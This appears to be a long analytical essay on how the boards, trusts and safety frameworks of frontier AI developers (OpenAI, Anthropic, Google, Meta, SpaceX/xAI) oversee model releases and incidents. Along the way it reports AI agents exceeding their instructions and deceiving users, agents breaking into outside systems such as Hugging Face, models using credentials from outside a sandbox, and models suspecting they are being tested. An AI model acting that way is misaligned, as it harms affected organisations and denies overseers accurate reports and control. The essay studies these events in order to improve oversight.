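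These two faults are worse together. Users can correct an agent that exceeds its instructions but honestly reports what it did. If the agent also deceives them, users and the company's evaluators may not find out.

Jain is part of management, and Jackson's account of the decision mentions no role for the board or the SSC. The committee may have pressed for the decision privately, since its proceedings are confidential, or management may have stopped the release before it reached the directors. The available evidence supports crediting OpenAI, but not its board, with the decision.

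There is a good case that internal oversight worked. OpenAI's staff tested the model for the right things, reported a bad result and won the argument about how to respond. The company gave up a release a day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson doubts that because investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. It is also better for staff to stop an unsafe release than for directors to have to overrule them.

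The events of September are a weak test of board oversight because management and the safety staff seem to have agreed. A board matters most when executives want to go ahead and the evidence is disputed. The cost was also lower than it might have been, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and OpenAI planned to build later versions from the same base model. A director might have asked whether GPT-6 Astra could pass the tests that its successor failed, especially after the British results came out the same day.

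### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He cites the company's record. Its agents had repeatedly broken into outside organisations, and when they accessed Australian government medical data, OpenAI apparently did not tell officials for weeks. He also argues that any developer, whatever its record, gains from having the best model on the market and may lose customers to rivals if it holds back. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

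The argument from competition is the stronger of the two, because better directors at OpenAI would not solve the problem. Even a committee that judged every model correctly could control only OpenAI's releases. A company that rightly withholds a model can also cause harm indirectly, if its customers move to a more dangerous one.

A government that decides on releases would face many of the SSC's difficulties. It would need experts, most of whom work in the industry, and it would rely on developers for access and news of failures in internal testing. If it examined only models awaiting release, it would have had no warning of the Hugging Face breach. Its main advantages are that it can bind every developer in its territory and has no product to sell. The British institute's work also suggests that a public body can find things that a company's own tests miss.

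OpenAI accepts some of this. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and for government measures to help pace development. Jackson's argument goes further than public evaluation, because it requires the public body to have a veto.

### Safety cases and the November account

OpenAI changed its internal procedures after the breach. It now expects responders to pause the activity behind any of the most serious alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Astra-class models must also pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them internally. These measures address what went wrong between May and July more directly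 than any change to the board could.

Another proposal concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the news about GPT-6.1 broke, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the way new abilities emerge in AI models makes the models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents.

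A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this test is unlikely to harm anyone outside the company". It then makes supporting claims, for example that the agents cannot reach the internet, that they cannot coordinate and that staff would notice if they tried. It has to give evidence for each supporting claim and state its assumptions. A director who cannot judge the main claim directly can ask who checked each supporting claim, and how.

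Writing such a safety case would probably not have led OpenAI to predict the July breach. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed that it worked, so it would have cited those tests. But the safety case could have changed what happened in late May. The team that saw agents online would only have needed to notice that this contradicted a written claim on which permission to run the test depended, not to grasp its full significance. Under a rule that any such contradiction reopens the case, the team would have escalated the matter within days.

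The company writes its own safety cases, and people who want a run to continue can build a persuasive argument from selective evidence. Directors may also trust a long document more than they should. It would help if someone outside the project were assigned to challenge the argument, and if the SSC received that criticism along with the safety case. The outside assessors who gained continuing access under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November could perhaps do this.

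OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, is the company's fullest account of its new practice. It divides the work into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and watches them closely. During external deployment, it also guards against misuse. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that training now takes place offline, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model on the internet, and that a research system must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

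A committee of part-time directors cannot make a decision in 35 seconds, or even in the few days between the resumption of tests in July and the break-in. It can help set the rules for an automatic stop beforehand and take part in the decision to restart. OpenAI took two or three days to resume its evaluations after the July outage, which left little time for a meeting. It took several weeks to restart its largest training run, which gave the SSC ample time to question the engineers and ask for an outside opinion.

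These changes should improve what directors see, mainly because staff will notice more and have to record it, but they do less to ensure that the information reaches the SSC. OpenAI's published description of its new escalation rules mentions responding teams and the people who can stop a run, but not when someone must tell the SSC. More monitoring will also produce more alerts, and directors may learn nothing from them if they receive hundreds. A more useful rule would require management to tell the SSC promptly whenever a model gets past a control that the company had relied on, even if nobody yet knows why or whether it matters.

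## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, divides oversight between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whereas OpenAI's nonprofit directors oversee safety themselves, through the SSC. Anthropic's board oversees management and approves the company's safety framework. The LTBT, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The trustees can replace directors who neglect safety, but they can vote on very few safety decisions.

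### Class T stock and the trustees' powers

Stockholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove them, so directors have good reason to put stockholders first. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that this is a particular problem in AI because much of the harm could fall on people who have no dealings with the company. The directors of a PBC may weigh those people's interests, but the public can't vote them out if they don't, so Anthropic gave that power to the trust.

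The trust holds Class T stock, which has almost no economic value but lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. The gradual start gave the company time to correct mistakes in a structure it called an experiment.

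The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. The trustees now elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year so that trustees regularly have to satisfy their colleagues.

The trustees must receive advance notice of certain major actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). They also have a broad right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but it helps only trustees who know what to ask for. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit.

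The trust agreement lets the company, or groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust if the trustees neglect their duties. They are the parties least likely to complain that the trustees have been too lenient. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce OpenAI's safety commitments, are more independent.

### From one director to a majority, and back to half

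The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps of the data software company Confluent, in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not mention in its announcement that the trust had chosen him, and loops worked it out by elimination.

In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board, which had grown to seven seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

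The majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May and left the trust with three of the six sitting directors. According to loops, the company's certificate of incorporation lets the chief executive break ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the three trust-appointed directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in favor of his own management's plan. The seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

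Critics had already complained that the trust was slow to appoint directors, and loops urged it to fill the vacancy. Anthropic's 2023 announcement partly answers the complaint, because it promised a gradual start and a majority by 2027, and the trust met that deadline a year early. That does not explain why a seat that decides whether the trust's appointees hold a majority stayed empty for at least five months. A careful search for a director with no conflicts of interest may take that long, but the trustees could have appointed someone temporarily.

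The trust has also had trouble keeping its own seats filled. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But trustees who may later work for Anthropic have something to lose by opposing its management, even though they own no shares. A waiting period between the two roles would be an easy remedy.

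### What the trustees and directors know

By late October the trust had four members, and six people sat on the board.

| Member | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chair of the trust | Global health; runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | National security; runs a Washington research centre |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economics; led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis |
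| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Astrophysics; advises the US government on defence and technology |
| Reed Hastings | Director elected by the trust | Built a technology company |
| Chris Liddell | Director elected by the trust | Corporate finance |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director elected by the trust | Medicine; oversaw the development and approval of more than 35 new drugs |
| Dario Amodei | Director | AI research; Anthropic's chief executive |
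| Daniela Amodei | Director and chair of the board | Anthropic's president |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Venture capital |

These people may have to judge whether testers gave a model good enough tools, whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test, or whether a filter would stop a determined attacker. Dario Amodei is the only director known for building frontier models, and he leads the management that the board oversees. Like OpenAI's outside directors in 2023, Anthropic's have to rely on insiders for technical advice.

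The trust used to have more of this expertise. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's SSC, and Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation. Only Shah remains from that group. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before its stock market listing, puts AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees specializes in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

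That may be enough for part of its work. A trustee can notice that a director never questions an evaluation without being able to run one. Stubbs can recognise weak statistics, and Bernanke has dealt with experts who disagreed during a crisis. Narasimhan comes from an industry that must show a drug is safe before selling it, and he presumably knows how a trial run by the seller can mislead. But his company's scientists have to persuade a regulator, while Anthropic mostly has to satisfy only itself. The Cambridge residents heard experts challenge each other, and the trustees would have to ask for an outside review to do the same.

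### How others can overrule the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders can agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required share grows over time.

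Stockholders need some protection from incompetent trustees who might damage the company, since nobody outside the trust elects the trustees. However, trustees may hesitate to do anything that investors strongly oppose if those investors can abolish the trust. How serious this is depends on the size of the supermajority and on who holds the shares. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' article gave the size of the supermajority, and critics complained for years that they could not assess the trust without the full agreement. In early October 2026, loops asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, along with a voting agreement that might restrict the trust's choice of directors.

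Anthropic answered the main part of this criticism, that the trust agreement was secret, by filing the agreement with its registration statement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the 33 exhibits. However, the public had to wait three years, and Anthropic published the agreement only when it wanted to sell shares.

The stock market listing brings new limits on the trust. Under the structure in the registration statement, Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which lets them elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The trust elects the other four, but 凤凰网 reports that one of these seats is "designated". For that seat, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice of director, or its attempt to remove the director without cause, and leave the decision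 to an employee vote.

The trust can therefore fill three seats freely, the founders can fill three, and the employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees might use this power to protect the company's mission from bad trustees, or to protect their jobs and the value of their shares. At OpenAI in 2023, almost the entire staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

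### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

The trust elects most of the board, but Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), assigns most of the work of judging models to two members of management: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

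| Matter | Management | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk assessment is adequate and development or release can go ahead | Decides | Hears afterwards | Hears afterwards |
| The same decision, if the danger from rivals' models plays a major role in the argument | Proposes | Must approve | Must approve |
| Changes to the policy | Proposes | Must approve | Gives advice |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Selects | Gives advice | Must approve |
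| An extra outside review | Must arrange it if the trust asks | Can trigger one in some cases | Can demand one |
| A confirmed breach of the policy that creates a material safety risk | Investigates | Must hear promptly | No specific right to hear |

The main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, the company's experts describe what the models can do, what safeguards are in place and how much danger remains. They also assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Colleagues criticise the draft, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and make the final decision. They must promptly send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

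Sending directors the criticism of an evaluation as well as its conclusion is a good rule, because directors who can't find the weak point themselves may still be able to follow an argument between employees who can. The trust also gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards.

But Anthropic can usually release a model without the agreement of anyone on the board or the trust. The Risk Reports do not follow the release schedule. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of the risks, but the policy requires no vote. If a model it uses only internally is dangerous, the company has 30 days from recognising the danger to publish an analysis. That could be far too long, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after their tests resumed.

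The board could still order management to stop, or appoint a new chief executive. The trust can remove the directors it elected, subject to the new limits. These powers are much harder to use than a right to withhold approval. A director who wants to stop a release would have to learn about it in time and persuade colleagues to overrule executives who have already made up their minds.

The board and the trust can each veto a risk report that relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk. For example, a report might estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe but argue that 0.9 percentage points would exist without Anthropic. If management relied mainly on the remaining 0.1 points, both bodies would have to approve the report. If management argued that the model's benefits justified the full 1%, it could proceed without their approval. The rule covers an argument that companies can easily abuse,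 but executives can avoid it by openly accepting a larger risk.

Someone also has to decide whether the comparison with rivals played a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so this decision probably falls to one of the people the veto is supposed to check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes a lower bar, under which the veto applies if a decision rests partly on marginal risk. Adopting that wording would make the veto harder to avoid.

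The trust can stop company decisions about these reports and the choice of outside reviewers, but it has no general right to stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, tells investors more broadly that the trust can stop company decisions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the most important decisions.

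### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Before February 2026, the RSP committed Anthropic to keeping the risks from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do on its own and a list of what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the second list if other developers don't.

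Anthropic argues that safety depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. The argument may be correct, but any developer can make it about the others, and none has to show that its own pause would make things worse.

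Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Such evidence will be hard to get, because competitors keep their best models secret. Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, as version 3.1 clarified in April, but it is not required to.

The new policy gave up some firm commitments in exchange for more disclosure, including the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. According to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.2, from April 29, gave the trust its power to request outside reviews, its veto over the choice of reviewers and its right to regular briefings. So the trust gained direct influence over evidence in the same month that its appointees briefly became a majority of the board. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological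 weapons.

Directors may have to form an opinion on a Risk Report before the outside review is finished. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review first, which would be a considerable improvement because directors would have an independent opinion while they could still act on it.

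### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made its best-known decision under uncertainty on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that it could, but the test results were worrying enough that the company could not rule this out the way it had for earlier models. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

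Anthropic therefore activated the stronger safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include tighter security against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers. Users with a legitimate need can get exemptions from the classifiers.

The decision was up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy at the time required them to inform the board and the trust before going ahead with a release. The current version requires them to do so promptly after approving a Risk Report, so the board and the trust have lost a chance to object beforehand.

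Anthropic's "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release a model without safeguards. They have to show that the model is not dangerous, whereas under an ordinary rule the safety team would have to show that it is dangerous before the company adds safeguards.

Suppose Anthropic considers a threshold ruled out if there is less than a 5% chance that the model has crossed it, and proven if the chance is above 90%. A test raises an alarm for 90% of models that have crossed the threshold and for 20% of those that have not. The chance after the test depends on how likely the danger seemed beforehand:

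| Chance before the test | After a reassuring result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 53% |
| 50% | 11% | 82% |

A company that waits for proof wouldn't add safeguards in any of these cases, even after two alarming results. Under Anthropic's rule, it would add them in three of the four. The bottom row shows why the rule becomes more demanding as models improve. When people already think a model has an even chance of being dangerous, a reassuring result from a fairly good test can't rule the danger out.

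This approach suits a divided board. Directors who put the chance at 11% and 82% disagree strongly about the model, but both would have to vote for safeguards. They need to agree only that neither can show the chance is below 5%. The approach also gives the company a reason to develop better tests, because only a convincing test would let it go without the safeguards.

A 5% cut-off makes sense if leaving out necessary safeguards would be about 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones. That ratio seems reasonable for the classifiers. Anthropic's researchers reported earlier in 2025 that a version of them raised computing costs by about 24% and increased the share of users' requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. Some of those refusals would have affected students and biologists with innocent questions, and the security measures also slowed Anthropic's own staff.

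The rule protects people only as well as the safeguards it triggers. Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The company called this a minor revision. The change may have had good technical reasons, but it made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company had to meet it. The board has to approve policy changes, so this was a good time for directors to ask why the change could not wait.

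### When ruling out becomes too hard

The rule is harder to keep when the safeguards cost more. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. If the power of AI systems normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth. To judge whether the pace has doubled, executives have to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which is largely a matter of opinion.

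On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May 2025, doubt alone had triggered the full safeguards. This time, Anthropic instead published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for all its stronger models.

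Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the old safety levels with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. In principle, the developer still bears the burden of proof. For automated research, Anthropic recommends protection against the most capable state hackers and controls on what a company's own chief executive can do with its models, but it does not commit to doing all of this on its own. The company has kept its ASL-3 protections against weapons, which are affordable, and made fewer firm promises where the precautions would be extremely expensive. Mowshowitz adds that automating AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, so the directors would have to treat a commercial success as a reason to slow down.

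### The Mythos models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and other organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

This response was stricter than the one to Claude Opus 4, which anyone could use once the safeguards were in place. The evidence was also clearer, because engineers can check whether a flaw is real, while nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a weapon. But Anthropic said the RSP did not require the restriction. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking. The decision therefore shows that management was willing to give up revenue for safety, but it reveals much less about the board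 or the trust, neither of which had a formal vote on it under the policy.

OpenAI's framework does include a threshold for hacking, which Astra reached. A similar threshold at Anthropic might not have changed the decision on Mythos Preview, but it would have given directors a written standard to apply when management later wanted to offer such a model more widely.

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to order this on June 12, and that the models returned on July 1. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's board or trust has ever blocked a release.

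Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November depended on its judgment of the model's behavior. According to Help Net Security, the company rated the risk of unsafe conduct in high-stakes settings as low. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment), the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often included suspicions that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

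A director applying the May 2025 rule would ask whether these tests rule out dangerous behavior, and they probably don't. Under the current policy, management must make a strong enough argument that the risk is low, and management also decides whether it has done so. It needs the approval of the board and the trust only if comparisons with rivals play a major role in the argument.

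## Google, Meta and SpaceX, and the laws on large developers

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave some power to a body whose members are supposed to put the public ahead of investors. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, have no such body. At each, one or two founders control most of the shareholders' votes. Google might have had a different arrangement, because the founders of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, spent years asking for one.

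### DeepMind's attempts to become independent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology.

*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, describes a stronger agreement than this suggested. Before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board, so that Google could not take it over alone. Hodson relied on anonymous sources, one of whom said all three founders sat on the board. The companies had not disclosed the other members.

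The founders understood the technology far better than most outside trustees would, but they would have been judging their own work. The panel's power also seems to have depended on somebody first deciding that AGI existed, much as the OpenAI board's power over Microsoft's rights did.

DeepMind did create one panel of outsiders. In 2016 it started a health division that needed sensitive patient information, and Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. In November 2018 Google moved DeepMind's health team into a new health division of its own, and the panel closed. The panel had existed only because a subsidiary chose to have one, so it didn't survive the parent company's reorganisation.

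The founders also wanted a separate legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Google called off the talks. Hassabis told staff in April that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Such executives can stop a project more easily than outsiders can, but they also run the business that would lose money if they did.

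DeepMind's finances probably explain much of the failure. It lost £282 million in 2017, and the £54 million it billed to other Alphabet companies covered only about a quarter of what it spent on staff. Google had little reason to give up control of research it was paying for. The founders had some leverage, because many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and could have left for a competitor. But they asked for independence after they had sold the company. Anthropic's founders set up their trust while they were still raising money, so new investors had to accept it if they wanted shares.

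### Founders' votes

Most companies give each share one vote. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX also have shares with ten votes each, and their founders own most of these. In 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's. The Next Web (2026) describes SpaceX's arrangement as more extreme than usual.

Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He had 85% of the votes before the company went public in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Pension funds that objected to the share structure put his voting power after the sale at 79%, with 42% of the equity. Fortune (2026) reported in an article on their letter that only the holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk from his posts and that he controls those shares, so he cannot be removed without his consent.

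The arrangement has no end date. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, wants extra votes to expire within seven years of a stock market listing unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026) objected that the company's ten-vote shares lose their extra votes only when their owner transfers them. Someone who owned all the ten-vote shares could sell most of them and still have a majority of the votes, as long as they kept more than one-eleventh of the company (about 9%).

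The same votes decide shareholder proposals. In 2024 Trillium Asset Management proposed adding AI oversight to the charter of Alphabet's audit and compliance committee, and the proposal failed. At Meta, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed could get no more than about 39% of the vote, even if every other shareholder supported it.

### What a director's objection is worth

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 and did so, although he was back within five days. SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk even if all the others agreed that he was ignoring a serious danger. They could refuse to approve a release, if the decision came to the board, but Musk could then replace the directors who had refused. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that his ten-vote shares allow him to elect a majority of the directors, and that he can elect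 the rest for as long as he has most of the total votes.

A director at such a company can still persuade the founder, who may want honest advice, or resign and give regulators and staff a reason to look more closely. Both options are useful, but the founder does not have to worry that a dissenting director will win over the shareholders. Alphabet is a little different because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not control the votes. Its directors could dismiss him if Page and Brin, who both sit on the board, agreed or did not intervene.

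SpaceX's directors are also less independent than most. The Standard's *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* reports that the company does not need a majority of independent directors, only a fully independent audit committee. One director, Antonio Gracias, runs the investment firm Valor. According to Business Reporter, xAI's subsidiaries signed three AI infrastructure leases with Valor worth about $20.2 billion. If Gracias had to vote on whether to pause xAI's training, his decision would affect one of his own firm's largest customers. Another director, Donald Harrison, is an executive at Google, which competes with xAI.

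Investors may have trouble finding out what is happening inside SpaceX's AI business. In March 2026 Musk posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after many of its staff had left. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports SOC Investment Group's complaint that SpaceX's filing did not mention this. The group was worried about the value of xAI's assets rather than safety, but such turnover can also weaken the safety evidence that reaches directors.

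Google and Meta leave most decisions about frontier models to internal bodies. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework named three councils that might review a response to a dangerous model, including one on AGI safety. The current version refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Meta's framework mentions a leadership team. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts, not on the release of AI models. Meta's directors have a recent reason to ask how internal decision-making works in practice, because Not For Private Gain reports that models from Meta and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them outside a sandbox.

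### The case for integrated management

One good argument for keeping oversight inside the company is that a council of senior employees can understand test results much faster than outside directors can. Another is that a large company has lawyers, security teams and auditors who have dealt with other dangerous products. Google DeepMind describes its safety framework as a complement to Google's existing practices on AI responsibility, so the framework may show only part of what the company does.

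In principle, founder control can also help with safety. When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, Page and Brin argued that their extra votes would let the company plan for the long term without pressure from investors. By the same reasoning, a founder who thought a model was too dangerous could withhold it for a year without fear of losing his job, a fear that might stop the chief executive of an ordinary company from doing the same.

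The weakness is that everything depends on one person's judgement. A board whose advisers disagree has to find some way to combine their estimates, but a founder can act on his own estimate. He may well be right, but if he is too optimistic, nobody has the power to correct him. A founder's concern about AI doesn't remove the problem. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, and xAI's safety framework lists loss of control among the most prominent risks, yet the company weakened several of the framework's commitments in 2025.

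### Twelve safety frameworks compared

The evidence about xAI comes from a 2025 paper by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% on one it covered moderately well and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may" do so.

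The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. Each area counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, and its average of 34% was the best result.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Risk oversight by the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
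| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 10% or less |

Stelling and colleagues found that only three developers had any substantial risk oversight by a board committee, and even that count is generous. OpenAI scored well because its framework lets the Safety and Security Committee review decisions and lets the board reverse them. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves the final decision to its board or a risk management committee. Anthropic's board approved changes to the company's policy and received reports, but the policy did not name a risk committee. Anthropic received a separate score of 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the only clear example of an additional oversight body.

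Other checks on management were also rare. Seven developers scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Both are standard in banking, so developers could adopt existing practice. A developer that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. The equivalent figure for risk analysis was only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

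The scores measure companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. OpenAI's 90% reflects the powers its framework gives the SSC, but there is little public evidence of how the SSC used them when OpenAI released Astra. A company with strong internal practices and a vague document would score badly. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it looked at more than frameworks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third of the twelve.

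Some of the documents changed while the researchers were working. In February 2025 xAI promised that outsiders would test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds from the final version. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. Google DeepMind changed one threshold from roughly doubling the pace of AI progress compared with 2020–2024 to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Its new version also lets the company take marginal risk into account. Either company might have had good reasons for these changes, but neither published a clear explanation.

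Several of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy, but the current version gives the board and the LTBT a vote on some risk reports. OpenAI published its framework in April 2025, and its agreements with two attorneys general have since strengthened the SSC. Scores for safety frameworks also wouldn't reflect that xAI now belongs to a company whose shareholders can't outvote Musk.

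### What the laws require of boards

Lawmakers have started to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on governance. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

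The Code deals with boards more directly than any of the American laws. A company should assign responsibility for each of four tasks: overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and checking that the whole process works. It can assign oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. This structure closely resembles the three lines model, which frontier developers had hardly used before the Code.

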